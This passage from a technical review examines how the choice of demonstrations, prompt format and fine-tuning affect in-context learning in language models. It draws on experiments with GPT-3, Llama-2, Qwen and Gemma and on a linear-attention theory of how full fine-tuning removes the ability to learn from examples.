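Results with random demonstrations vary from one draw to the next. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tried five random sets on the sentiment dataset SST-2. Four gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%.

They instead chose demonstrations by similarity. A separate model, called an encoder, turns the query and every available example into vectors. The examples whose vectors are nearest to the query's go into the prompt with their answers. On 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten nearest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. Both sets came from the same training data, so the 15-point difference was not due to a change of dataset.

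The researchers also used labelled SST-2 sentences as demonstrations for classifying film reviews from another dataset, IMDB. Three random demonstrations gave an average accuracy of 87.95%, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points over five draws. The three nearest gave 91.99%, or 93.43% when the researchers first tuned the encoder on SST-2.

With the untuned encoder, a majority vote of the neighbours' labels was only 50.20% accurate, the same as guessing, so GPT-3 was not just copying labels from the nearest examples. The neighbours probably resembled the query in subject or wording rather than in sentiment, but they still made useful demonstrations. With the tuned encoder, the vote was 92.46% accurate, so the labels in the prompt were enough to predict most of the answers.

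Choosing demonstrations similar to the query helped less when the query was unlike the examples in the pool. When the task was to turn table cells into sentences, it raised BLEU from 31.2 to 47.8 on tables whose headers also appeared in the pool, but only from 25.6 to 32.9 on tables with new headers. On TriviaQA, choosing similar demonstrations with the untuned encoder gave a slightly lower score than choosing at random (57.5% versus 59.2%).

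SST-2 and IMDB use the same two labels in the same way and differ only in their texts, so this is a case of covariate shift. Similar demonstrations are riskier when the same text would get a different label in the new dataset.

### Similar texts, different labels

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, using sentences that several people had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The raters disagreed on about 40% of labels. The researchers treated each of 878 raters as a separate test dataset and asked Qwen3.5-4B to predict that person's ratings. One set of prompts used random examples from the person's own earlier ratings, at most 40 in total. The others used the sentences most similar to the one being rated, drawn from pools that included more and more of other people's ratings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

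| Demonstrations | Random, own ratings | Similar, own ratings | Similar, own and 100 other raters | Similar, all 1,481 raters | Similar, other raters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 46.5 | 36.7 |
| 8 | 51.9 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 49.6 | 37.2 |
| 16 | 65.2 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 50.9 | 38.5 |
| 32 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 85.8 | 52.0 | 38.1 |

Similar demonstrations were far better than random ones when the right person had labeled them. When only other people had labeled them, they were worse than random ones at every prompt length, and adding more hardly helped. The larger Qwen3.5-27B had the same problem, reaching 88.2% with four similar demonstrations from the right person but only 38.1% with four from other people.

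In the first column, accuracy nearly doubles as the random prompts grow to include most of a person's ratings, so a few examples very close to the test sentence may account for much of that gain. This suggests the test was unusual, since most people who write prompts won't have such close matches.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on what demonstrations from another dataset can achieve when there are two possible labels. Call the pool of demonstrations P and the test dataset Q. Let ε be the largest share of test inputs on which P's labels may be an unreliable guide, for example because P favours the opposite label. For any classifier f,

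R_Q(f) − R_Q* ≤ ε + (λ/κ) · (R_P(f) − R_P*).

R is the error rate and R* is the lowest possible error rate, so each side measures avoidable error. λ limits how much more or less common an input can be in one dataset than in the other. κ measures how clearly P's labels indicate the right answer on the remaining inputs, compared with Q's. If the model learns P perfectly, the second term falls to zero but ε remains.

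No method that uses only P can guarantee an avoidable error below ε/2. In the worst case, P contains no information about which label Q assigns to the unreliable inputs, so the method can do no better than guessing and is wrong on them half the time. If only the mix of texts changes, ε is zero, and enough similar demonstrations can in principle remove the avoidable error.

The better choice therefore depends on how many demonstrations the prompt can hold. In experiments with artificial data, Zhu and colleagues compared examples from P that were similar to the query with random examples from Q. With 16 examples in the prompt, the similar ones were better until roughly 40–50% of P's labels were wrong. With 512, the random ones were already better when about 8% were wrong, because so many random examples are likely to include some close to the query.

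A common shortcut in testing tuned models is to take the demonstrations from the tuning data, because it is already labelled. If the new dataset uses labels differently, the prompt repeats the misleading labels that the model learned in training. A low score would then not show that the model had lost the ability to learn from its prompt, since it might be following the prompt exactly.

### Demonstrations from another kind of problem

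In cross-task transfer, the demonstrations may pose a different kind of question from the query. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues took demonstrations from one reasoning dataset and queries from another. Five of their six datasets test logic, and the sixth is the maths set GSM8K. An encoder chose the demonstrations most similar to each query. The table shows how many points the demonstrations added to the zero-shot accuracy of three of Google's Gemma 3 models (2025).

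| Demonstrations from | Test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| GSM8K | LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| LogicalDeduction | ProntoQA | −2.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GSM8K | ProofWriter | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| ProntoQA | GSM8K | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Demonstrations from other datasets mostly raised the largest model's scores but often lowered the smallest model's. Small differences for the 4B model are unreliable, because its zero-shot score on LogicalDeduction varied between about 56% and 63% across the paper's comparisons. The baseline is a prompt without demonstrations, so the results don't show how much better demonstrations from the test's own dataset would have been.

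The method of choosing examples mattered as much as their source. When the researchers picked LogicalDeduction examples by shared words instead of with the encoder, the 4B model's score on ProntoQA fell by 27.6 points instead of 2.4. They did not fine-tune the model between the two tests. If they had given the examples chosen by shared words to a tuned model and those chosen with the encoder to its starting model, the result would have looked like severe forgetting.

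Liu, Li and colleagues think that a demonstration from another domain helps when its reasoning is structured like the reasoning the query needs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B missed a step in an argument when given no demonstrations, but included it after seeing a similar argument on another subject. They used a language model to classify the structures and describe their approach as heuristic, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) starts from the same idea. It argues that reasoning structures vary too much between tasks for people to match them by hand, and proposes a way to choose demonstrations automatically.

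Checking that every demonstration is correct does not prevent these losses. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and Yang (2026) altered demonstrations but kept each answer right for its input. Accuracy on sentiment, logic and maths problems could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered demonstrations. Much of the research on fine-tuning and few-shot prompting uses small models, which are the most affected by such changes.

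### How a prompt can favour one model

Most comparisons before and after fine-tuning give both models the same prompt, but that prompt can favour one of them. Suppose the starting model scores 70% with prompt X and 66% with prompt Y, while the tuned model scores 65% and 71%. Fine-tuning would appear to lower the score by five points if only X were tested, and raise it by five if only Y were. With the better prompt for each model, the tuned model leads by one point.

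Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, corrected for this by choosing prompts separately for each model. They compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built on, mostly Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The medical training was usually further pretraining on biomedical articles, sometimes with question-answer pairs or conversations, so it was broader than fine-tuning on a single dataset.

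For each model and test, the researchers combined 11 prompt layouts with 10 random sets of three demonstrations. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and used the best one for the final test. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

The choice of prompt could reverse the result. Clinical-Camel-70B is a medical version of Llama-2-70B, and 11 of the medical knowledge tests were suitable for comparing the two. With three demonstrations, when the prompt was chosen separately for each model, the medical version won on none of the 11 tests and lost on 4. When both models used the prompt that suited the medical version, it won on 6 and lost on none. On one test, apart from the demonstrations, the two models' preferred prompts differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

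Here the bias favoured the medical model. A prompt chosen for the starting model could just as easily make a tuned model seem to have lost an ability. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if a researcher develops a prompt on the starting model and reuses it after tuning.

Some losses remained even with separate prompts. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that seven medical models won, tied or lost on the knowledge tests. The models wrote their answers freely in half of the tests and could only choose among the option letters in the rest.

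| Prompt | Answers | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Free | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Three demonstrations | Free | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Zero-shot | Option letters only | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
| Three demonstrations | Option letters only | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |

Restricting the answers to letters removed more than half the losses. Many medical models had apparently become worse at giving answers the scoring program could read, as in the format specialisation described earlier. Three well-chosen demonstrations often failed to correct this.

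The effect of medical training on few-shot performance varied by model, as did the effect of adding demonstrations. With free answers, Clinical-Camel won on three of the 11 tests and lost on one zero-shot, but won on none and lost on four with demonstrations. Its starting model had no instruction tuning, so demonstrations may have taught it what the medical version had already learned. Meditron-7B, made from Llama-2-7B, lost on 30.8% of tests zero-shot and 76.9% with demonstrations. BioMistral-7B won on 30.8% of tests zero-shot and 46.2% with demonstrations, and lost on none in either case.

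These models date from 2023 and 2024. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, included newer models such as MedGemma-27B, and most medical models still performed worse than their general-purpose counterparts. But five randomly chosen demonstrations were very effective on its tasks.

### Whether a tuned model still uses its demonstrations

Even with a well-chosen prompt, accuracy alone can't show whether the model is learning from the demonstrations. He and Hu's swapped-label test of Llama-2-7B avoids this problem because its labels are arbitrary. Each of the 480 episodes had four demonstrations and a new item to label. Without the demonstrations, the model was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

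When the researchers swapped the labels in the demonstrations, they still counted the original answer as correct. A model that learns from its prompt should score below 50% after the swap, while one that ignores its prompt should score about the same as before. The drop in a model's score measures how much it follows its demonstrations.

He and Hu tuned the model in four ways, each for 5,000 steps on the same mixture of instructions. They updated all the weights, froze the attention weights, froze the feed-forward layers that process each token separately, or updated all the weights while rewarding changes in attention. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

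| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.9 | 36.3 | 30.6 (23.1 to 37.9) |
| All weights updated | 62.3 | 43.5 | 18.8 (11.5 to 26.0) |
| Attention frozen | 66.3 | 36.0 | 30.2 (23.5 to 37.1) |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 65.6 | 38.1 | 27.5 (20.6 to 34.6) |
| All updated, attention change rewarded | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.2 (29.2 to 41.3) |

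Full fine-tuning reduced the gap between accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with swapped labels by 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points when the demonstrations had correct labels and rose by 7.2 points when the labels were swapped, so the labels had less influence on the model's answers. Someone who used only correct demonstrations would have seen only the 4.6-point drop.

The decline after full tuning may be real even though the intervals before and after tuning overlap. If the two estimates were independent, the reported intervals would imply a drop of about 1 to 22 points. This calculation is rough because both estimates came from the same test. It also leaves out variation between training runs, and He and Hu ran most of their training only once. The result with frozen attention suggests that changes to attention caused the decline, but the intervals for the tuned models also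 overlap.

The choice of labels affected the size of the gap even before fine-tuning. The gap was 53.7 points with X and Y as labels and 30.4 with "foo" and "bar", each measured over 240 episodes. In a study that used different labels before and after fine-tuning, this difference could look like a change in the model.

The training data was a broad mixture of instructions, so the experiment does not show what tuning on a single dataset would do. In an earlier run, He and Hu used a domain-specific instruction set and a learning rate five times higher. Attention became much less sensitive to the demonstrations, but the run cannot separate the effects of the two changes, and the researchers treat it only as motivation for their main experiment.

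### Why attention is not enough

It would be convenient to detect learning from demonstrations by looking inside the model. He and Hu tested one such measure, which compares attention under prompts with correct and mismatched demonstrations. For the last token of the prompt, attention is a list of weights that add up to 1. If p and q are the lists for the two prompts, the squared distance between them is

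‖p − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2p · q ≤ 2.

The distance can therefore be at most √2, or about 1.414, which it reaches when all the attention in each prompt is on a single token and the two tokens are in different positions. The measure averages this distance over several layers and many prompts.

This measure was 0.516 in the starting model and 0.500 after ordinary full tuning, although the gap on the swapped-label test had shrunk by more than a third. It reached 1.413, almost the maximum, in the model rewarded for changing its attention. But on a held-out set of multiple-choice questions, that model did no better with correct demonstrations than with mismatched ones (a difference of −1.0 point). Its accuracy on 240 MMLU questions fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

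The reason is that the reward required attention to move but did not specify where. In the starting model, the token that received the most attention was a label 58% of the time. After the special training, this fell to 26%, and the model attended more to punctuation, formatting and other parts of the demonstrations. Attention to a comma in one prompt and a line break in the other would get a perfect score on the measure, even though neither token contains information about the answer.

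The question-answering test was a weak one, though, because the other three tuned models also showed almost no benefit from correct demonstrations, with differences between 0.5 and 3.5 points. On the swapped-label test, the model with the most extreme attention had the largest gap, so it had not stopped using demonstrations altogether. Its attention score did not show which tasks it could still use them for.

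### A design that separates the causes

A fairly small experiment could separate the effects of the tuning data, the test data and the demonstrations. It needs two datasets, A and B, that have the same task and label names but different texts, such as product reviews and film reviews. Researchers would compare the starting model, a copy tuned on A and a copy tuned on B. They would test each model on held-out examples from both datasets, with no demonstrations, with demonstrations from A and with demonstrations from B.

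Write F(m, T, D) for the score of model m on test T with demonstrations from D, and ∅ for a prompt without any. The change in the gain from demonstrations after tuning on A, when both the test and the demonstrations come from B, is

[F(tuned on A, B, B) − F(tuned on A, B, ∅)] − [F(start, B, B) − F(start, B, ∅)].

A negative value means demonstrations help less than they did before fine-tuning. The four scores show whether this is because the few-shot score fell or the zero-shot score rose. Repeating the tests with swapped labels in the demonstrations would show whether the model still follows its prompt.

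The remaining combinations would narrow down the cause of any loss:

- If the model tuned on A does badly on B with demonstrations from A but well with demonstrations from B, the problem lies mainly in the source of the demonstrations.
- If it does badly on B with either source, while the model tuned on B does well, the change of dataset is the likely cause.
- If both tuned models stop responding to swapped labels, even on the dataset they were tuned on, fine-tuning itself has probably made them less responsive to prompts.

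*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) carried out one part of this design with a forecasting model. Examples from the same unfamiliar classes as the query worked best, and examples from the training classes were only very slightly worse. The comparison varied the source of the examples but not the training, so it can't show whether training changed how the model used them.

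Each model should receive the same random sets of demonstrations, as well as the prompt that works best for it on separate validation data. Scoring both free answers and label probabilities would reveal changes in answer format. The main comparison would take six fine-tuning runs and 630 test runs, with ten random sets and one set of nearest neighbours from each source, correct and swapped labels, and three training runs for each tuned model.

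## A mathematical model of how fine-tuning damages in-context learning

Experiments on whole language models can show that demonstrations help less after fine-tuning, but they rarely show which weight changes are responsible. Lee and colleagues studied a single attention layer that does linear regression, a model small enough to solve with algebra. When they fine-tuned all of its weights for zero-shot accuracy, it lost the ability to learn from demonstrations, even on the task it was tuned for. Updating only one of its two weight matrices prevented most of the damage.

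### The prompt as a matrix

In linear regression, the answer is a weighted sum of the input's features plus some random noise. As an invented example, let x describe a flat by d measurements, such as its floor area and its distance from the centre, and let y be its rent. All these numbers are relative to the average flat. Then

y = θᵀx + noise,

where the task vector θ lists how much each feature adds to the rent in one city. The product θᵀx multiplies each feature by its price and adds up the results. Another city, with other prices, is another task.

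A few-shot prompt contains n flats from one city with their rents, followed by a new flat whose rent the model has to predict. Lee and colleagues write the prompt as a matrix Z with one column per flat:

```
1    1    ...   1    1
x₁   x₂   ...   xₙ   x
y₁   y₂   ...   yₙ   0
```

The zero in the bottom corner stands for the unknown rent. A zero-shot prompt has only the last column.

The attention layer uses two matrices to combine the columns. The query-key matrix Q determines how strongly the new flat draws on each column, and the value matrix V determines what it takes from that column. For a prompt with N columns, the layer computes

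f(Z) = Z + (1/N) · V Z Zᵀ Q Z,

and the entry that replaces the zero is its prediction, ŷ. Ordinary attention would first apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores for the columns into positive numbers that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which keeps the algebra manageable.

The formula becomes easier to read when multiplied out. Without the terms that are zero in every solution below, ŷ is the average, over all n + 1 columns, of

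(q + xᵢᵀAx) · (vᵀxᵢ + b·yᵢ).

The first bracket is the column's score. It consists of q, which is the same for every column, and a comparison between that column's flat and the new one, which depends on the matrix A. The second bracket is what the column contributes, with v weighting the flat's features and b weighting its rent. Q contains q and A, and V contains v and b.

### Before fine-tuning

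In pretraining, every prompt comes from a new random task, so the layer can't memorise any city's prices and must infer them from the demonstrations. If the pretraining prompts are long, the best weights are v = 0, q = 0, b close to 1 and A close to Σ⁻¹. Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The prediction is then the average of yᵢ · xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹x. A flat similar to the new one moves the prediction towards its own rent, and a flat with opposite features moves it the other way. With enough demonstrations, this average approaches θᵀx, the right answer in any city.

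With no demonstrations, the only rent in the prompt is the zero, so the layer predicts zero. This is the average rent, and the best prediction it can make without any information about the city.

Lee and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and answer. Their main example has five features, a noise variance of 0.1 and θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ = 1, where θ₀ is the task they later use for fine-tuning. The last condition means that, without noise, rents in that city would have a variance of 1. No method can get the expected error below 0.1, and always predicting the average gives 1.1. The pretrained layer has an error of 1.1 zero-shot and 0.1 with unlimited demonstrations. With one to four demonstrations it does worse than with none, because so few flats give a poor estimate of five prices.

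### Fine-tuning all the weights

The researchers then fine-tune the layer on θ₀ using prompts without demonstrations. Such a prompt has a single column, whose rent is zero, so the prediction is

ŷ = (q + xᵀAx) · vᵀx.

The best prediction is θ₀ᵀx. The model can match it for every flat only if the first bracket is constant, so the comparison xᵀAx must be zero. Lee and colleagues' solution is A = 0, q = 1/w, v = wθ₀ and b = 1, where w is any positive number. This reduces the zero-shot error to 0.1, the lowest possible.

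However, the layer needed A to learn from demonstrations. Without it, every column gets the same score, and the prediction for a few-shot prompt becomes

ŷ = θ₀ᵀx̄ + ȳ/w.

Here x̄ is the average of all the inputs in the prompt, including the new one, and ȳ is the average of the rents, with the unknown rent counted as zero. With no demonstrations, x̄ is the new flat and ȳ is zero, so the answer is right. With 20, the new flat is only one of 21 in the average. The layer has the correct prices for the city but applies them to the average flat in the prompt. As the number of demonstrations grows, both averages tend to zero, and the error rises to 1.1, the same as for always predicting the average rent.

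The error can be even higher with a few demonstrations. On the trained task, with n of them, it is

0.1 + n/(n + 1)² · [n + (1 + 1/w)² + 0.1/w²].

When Lee and colleagues trained such a layer, its errors matched the theory with w = 0.52. At that value, one demonstration raises the error from 0.1 to about 2.58. With 20 demonstrations, the error is about 1.41. Many other losses are explained by a mismatch between tuning and test data, but this one is not, because the task is the same.

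The loss is harder to see in a city where every price is reversed, so that its task vector is −θ₀. The fully tuned layer has a zero-shot error of 4.1 there, because it applies exactly the wrong prices. Unlimited demonstrations reduce the error to 1.1, but only by shrinking the layer's wrong predictions. The layer learns nothing about the new city's prices. Because this improvement of 3.0 is three times the pretrained layer's improvement of 1.0, measuring in-context learning by the gain from demonstrations would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had strengthened it.

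### Tuning only the value matrix

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to freeze Q, which does the comparing, and train only V. The zero-shot prediction is then vᵀx · xᵀΣ⁻¹x. The second factor is the new flat's score with itself. It averages d but is higher for unusual flats, so no choice of v gives the right answer every time. The best choice is v = θ₀/(d + 4), which leaves a zero-shot error of

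0.1 + 2/(d + 4) = 0.1 + 2/9 ≈ 0.32.

Value-matrix tuning therefore achieves 78% of the improvement of full fine-tuning. The remaining 22% requires removing the comparison that in-context learning depends on. With 100 features instead of five, the excess error would be only 0.02, so changing Q would help very little.

With unlimited demonstrations from a city with task vector θ, the prediction becomes (θ₀/9 + bθ)ᵀx. If b is 1, the layer learns the new city's prices correctly but adds a ninth of the old city's. The error is 0.1 + 1/81, or about 0.112, on every task. (Two figure captions in the paper give 1 and 3.1 for errors that its theorems put at 1.1 and 0.32.)

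This method protects only few-shot performance. On the reversed task, the zero-shot error still rises from 1.1 to about 3.43 because the layer cannot detect that the city has changed.

### Adding a few-shot loss

In a zero-shot prompt, b multiplies a zero, so zero-shot training doesn't determine its value. Lee and colleagues therefore tried adding a second training loss, computed on prompts with demonstrations from θ₀. This approach resembles the translation experiments that put demonstrations in the training prompts.

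With unlimited demonstrations, training with the extra loss gives b = 8/9. On the trained task, the θ₀/9 already stored in v and the 8θ₀/9 learned from the prompt add up to θ₀, and the error falls to 0.1. On the reversed task, the prompt contributes −8θ₀/9, so the sum is −7θ₀/9 instead of −θ₀, and the error is 0.1 + 4/81, about 0.149.

The reversed task is the extreme case. For tasks of equal size, the formulas imply that the few-shot loss helps when the cosine similarity between the new task vector and θ₀ is above 0.5, and hurts when it is lower. On a task with a similarity of zero, the error is 0.125 with the few-shot loss and 0.112 without it.

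The table also shows the errors that the same model implies for 20 demonstrations, assuming pretraining prompts of 20 demonstrations, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and w = 0.52 for full fine-tuning.

| Training | Zero-shot, θ₀ | 20 demonstrations, θ₀ | 20 demonstrations, −θ₀ | Unlimited, θ₀ | Unlimited, −θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
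| All weights | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Value matrix | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Value matrix, with few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.100 | 0.149 |

With a realistic number of demonstrations, value-matrix tuning does hurt performance on the reversed task, and adding the few-shot loss roughly doubles the harm. But in both cases the harm is small compared with that from full fine-tuning.

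Lee and colleagues also trained all the weights on both losses together. This gave low errors on θ₀ but high few-shot errors on −θ₀, so demonstrations from a single task did not preserve the ability to learn other tasks. The pattern was the same in layers with separate query and key matrices and in layers with two attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights).

### The test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct

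To see whether a language model behaves similarly, the researchers tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, with reasoning for each answer generated by GPT-4.1 mini. They applied LoRA to the query, key and value matrices together or to just one of them, and chose the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot score in the humanities. Their "full" fine-tuning therefore left most of the model frozen, including its feed-forward layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

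| Matrices tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, seven demonstrations | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, seven demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | 69.30 | 66.06 | 68.27 | 66.72 |
| Query | 66.05 | 68.57 | 67.42 | 71.17 |
| Key | 66.42 | 69.06 | 70.76 | 74.07 |
| Value | 70.21 | 67.75 | 65.22 | 71.35 |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.62 | 68.36 | 52.25 | 65.29 |

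The comparison between tuning all three matrices and tuning only the value matrix supports the theory. Tuning all three raised the zero-shot humanities score by 5.7 points but lowered the few-shot score by 4.1, so demonstrations now made the model worse on the subject it had trained on. Tuning only the value matrix raised the zero-shot score slightly more and lowered the few-shot score less. In STEM subjects, the model tuned this way lost 5.5 points zero-shot but only 0.4 few-shot, much as in the linear model, where demonstrations could correct the bias toward the trained task.

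Tuning only the value matrix lowered few-shot accuracy on humanities by 2.4 points, although Lee and colleagues describe this method as preserving few-shot accuracy. The tuned model also scored lower on humanities with demonstrations than without them. On social sciences, its accuracy with demonstrations was 72.86%, slightly below the 73.26% of the model with all three matrices tuned.

The results for single matrices fit the theory less well. If changes to the query-key comparison cause the damage, tuning only the key matrix should be harmful, but the model tuned this way lost only 1.1 points on humanities with demonstrations and gained 2.3 on STEM. It had also learned less, with a zero-shot gain of 2.8 points compared with 6.6 from tuning only the value matrix. For each point of zero-shot improvement, the few-shot loss on humanities was about 0.4 points for the key or value matrix alone,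 0.6 for the query matrix and 0.7 for all three together.

How much a model learns may therefore matter as well as which parts of it change. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports this for stored facts. Its experiments trained different parts of a model and froze the rest. The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it forgot, whichever part was trained. The experiments didn't test learning from demonstrations.

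With demonstrations in the prompt, the few-shot loss produced the predicted trade-off, raising the humanities score slightly and lowering the STEM score by 6 points. The zero-shot STEM score also fell to 52.25%, 13 points below the score with value-matrix tuning alone. The theory doesn't predict this second drop, since b has no effect on zero-shot answers.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution. The reported standard errors are at most about half a point, but they come from repeating the test three times on the same questions. The test had 1,000 questions in four subject areas, so if each area had the same number, the 2.4-point loss on humanities would amount to six questions.

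Lee and colleagues also asked the model to choose the range containing the number of words in an MMLU question, a task it was unlikely to have been trained on. The starting model scored 26.67% zero-shot, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the model tuned on the value matrix scored 47.76% and the fully tuned one 46.57%. The researchers consider this result supportive rather than conclusive, and the MMLU results illustrative.

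### Restoring old attention weights in larger models

In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same division of roles between the matrices on models of up to nine billion parameters. These models keep ordinary attention in only a few layers and use a linear form that needs less compute in the others. After supervised fine-tuning on worked mathematical reasoning, they often became worse at finding a fact planted in a very long text. The researchers then restored the original query and key weights in the ordinary attention layers and left everything else as it was after tuning.

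The table shows their results for the two-billion-parameter HypeNet model on two versions of the search test, both in texts of 128,000 tokens, and on a set of maths problems.

| Version of HypeNet-2B | Search test 2 | Search test 3 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Old query and key weights restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
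| Old value weights restored | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
| Query and key weights frozen during tuning | 76.4 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

Restoring the query and key weights recovered nearly all of the lost search ability and lowered the maths score by less than one point. Restoring the value weights gave much worse results on both search tests. This agrees with the linear model, in which Q controls what the layer attends to and V stores most of the new task. But the repair was less complete in the largest model. On search test 2 with 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B fell from 67.2% to 9.4% and recovered only to 19.6%.

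The damage also depended on the training data. Models tuned on ordinary instructions searched long texts about as well as before, or better. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to step-by-step reasoning, which they say mostly trains attention to nearby words. Their explanation differs from Lee and colleagues'. Finding a planted fact in a long text is also a simpler skill than inferring a task from examples.

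In Llama-2-7B, too, freezing attention kept the model responsive to swapped labels, but that experiment also froze the value weights, so it can't show which matrix matters.

### What the model leaves out

The most surprising prediction, that demonstrations ruin performance on the trained task, depends heavily on how simple the layer is. The new input can affect the layer's output only through an average over all the columns. In a full language model, the feed-forward layers could store the new task without any change to attention. Softmax would also let the model put nearly all its attention on the new input and almost none on the demonstrations. The model would then ignore the demonstrations, but they would not ruin its performance on the trained task.

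Results from real models agree with the theory on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Demonstrations often lowered the scores of the tuned Llama-2 models on the datasets they were tuned on. In the linear model, a single demonstration can undo all the benefit of fine-tuning, but in the translation experiments demonstrations made almost no difference on general text.

The theory also describes the weights that minimise the training loss, but real fine-tuning usually stops before reaching them. Because v is zero after pretraining, the first step of zero-shot training changes only the value matrix, and Q starts to change only once v has grown. A short run could therefore teach the model much of the task while leaving the comparison largely intact. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analyse the path that gradient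 descent takes in similar layers, but they study how in-context learning develops, not how fine-tuning damages it.

The layer also lacks normalisation, the step in a transformer that rescales a token's vector to a standard size. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught small transformers new facts and saw recall of some old facts collapse, then partly recover as training on the new facts continued. When they removed normalisation from a simplified model of the process, the recovery disappeared. Their experiments concern stored facts rather than in-context learning, but they show that a layer without normalisation may make a temporary loss look permanent.

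In the regression task, the prompt supplies everything the layer needs to know about a new city. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* points out that, in practice, demonstrations given to language models often serve to identify which stored knowledge to use. A few examples pairing countries with their capitals show a model what kind of answer to give, but the next capital has to come from its weights. Fine-tuning could damage that stored knowledge, or the model's access to it, even if the model could still compare examples.

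Finally, the layer always outputs a single number, so it can't develop the format specialisation seen in mT5. Lee and colleagues' theory concerns a different kind of damage, which could occur even in a model that always answers in the right format.

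## Whether in-context learning is erased or only suppressed

In Lee and colleagues' attention layer, fine-tuning all the weights removes the comparison between inputs, and no prompt can restore it. A full language model whose few-shot scores fall after fine-tuning may also have lost the ability to use demonstrations, or it may still have that ability but misinterpret the prompt and perform the task from its latest training.

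Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) propose the second explanation, suppression, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They suggest that a model first infers which task it faces and then performs it, and that fine-tuning mainly biases the first step. To get around this bias, they use conjugate prompting, which rewrites a request to look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating it into another language. If the model then performs the old task, the ability must have survived. Palit and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

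### Two steps that can fail

In the rent example, a model tuned on one city may keep using that city's prices when the demonstrations come from another. It may have lost the ability to infer prices from demonstrations, or it may still have that ability but treat every prompt as if it were about the first city.

Under the misjudgement account, enough demonstrations should overcome the bias towards the trained task, and so should wording that doesn't resemble the tuning data. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a task after reading the demonstrations are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the model treating the trained task as 1,000 times as likely as a new one, and each demonstration favours the new task by a factor of ten. Three demonstrations then make the two tasks equally likely, and five make the new one 100 times as likely.

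Earlier results only partly fit this. The Llama-2 model tuned on Amazon reviews began to summarise when the prompt's wording changed. But the mT5 model tuned on True/False answers still scored almost zero on TriviaQA when given four demonstrations with ordinary answers, which should have been overwhelming evidence against answering True or False. Either its bias toward those answers was enormous or it had become worse at using demonstrations as evidence.

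Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, found that small transformers that learn rules from examples could become slow to adopt richer rules after further training. The inputs were 16 ordered positions, each labelled 0 or 1. Under the simple rules, every label from some position onward is 1. Under the richer rules, the 1s stop at a later position. The researchers traced the slowness to the training data, which had changed the prior probability the models assigned to each kind of rule. The lost response could still be decoded and largely recovered.

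### Correcting the task from inside the model

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the inference step inside larger models. They used LoRA to tune four chat models from 2023 and 2024 on a sequence of classification tasks, generation tasks or a mix of the two. The table gives average scores on four other tests, first zero-shot and then with five demonstrations.

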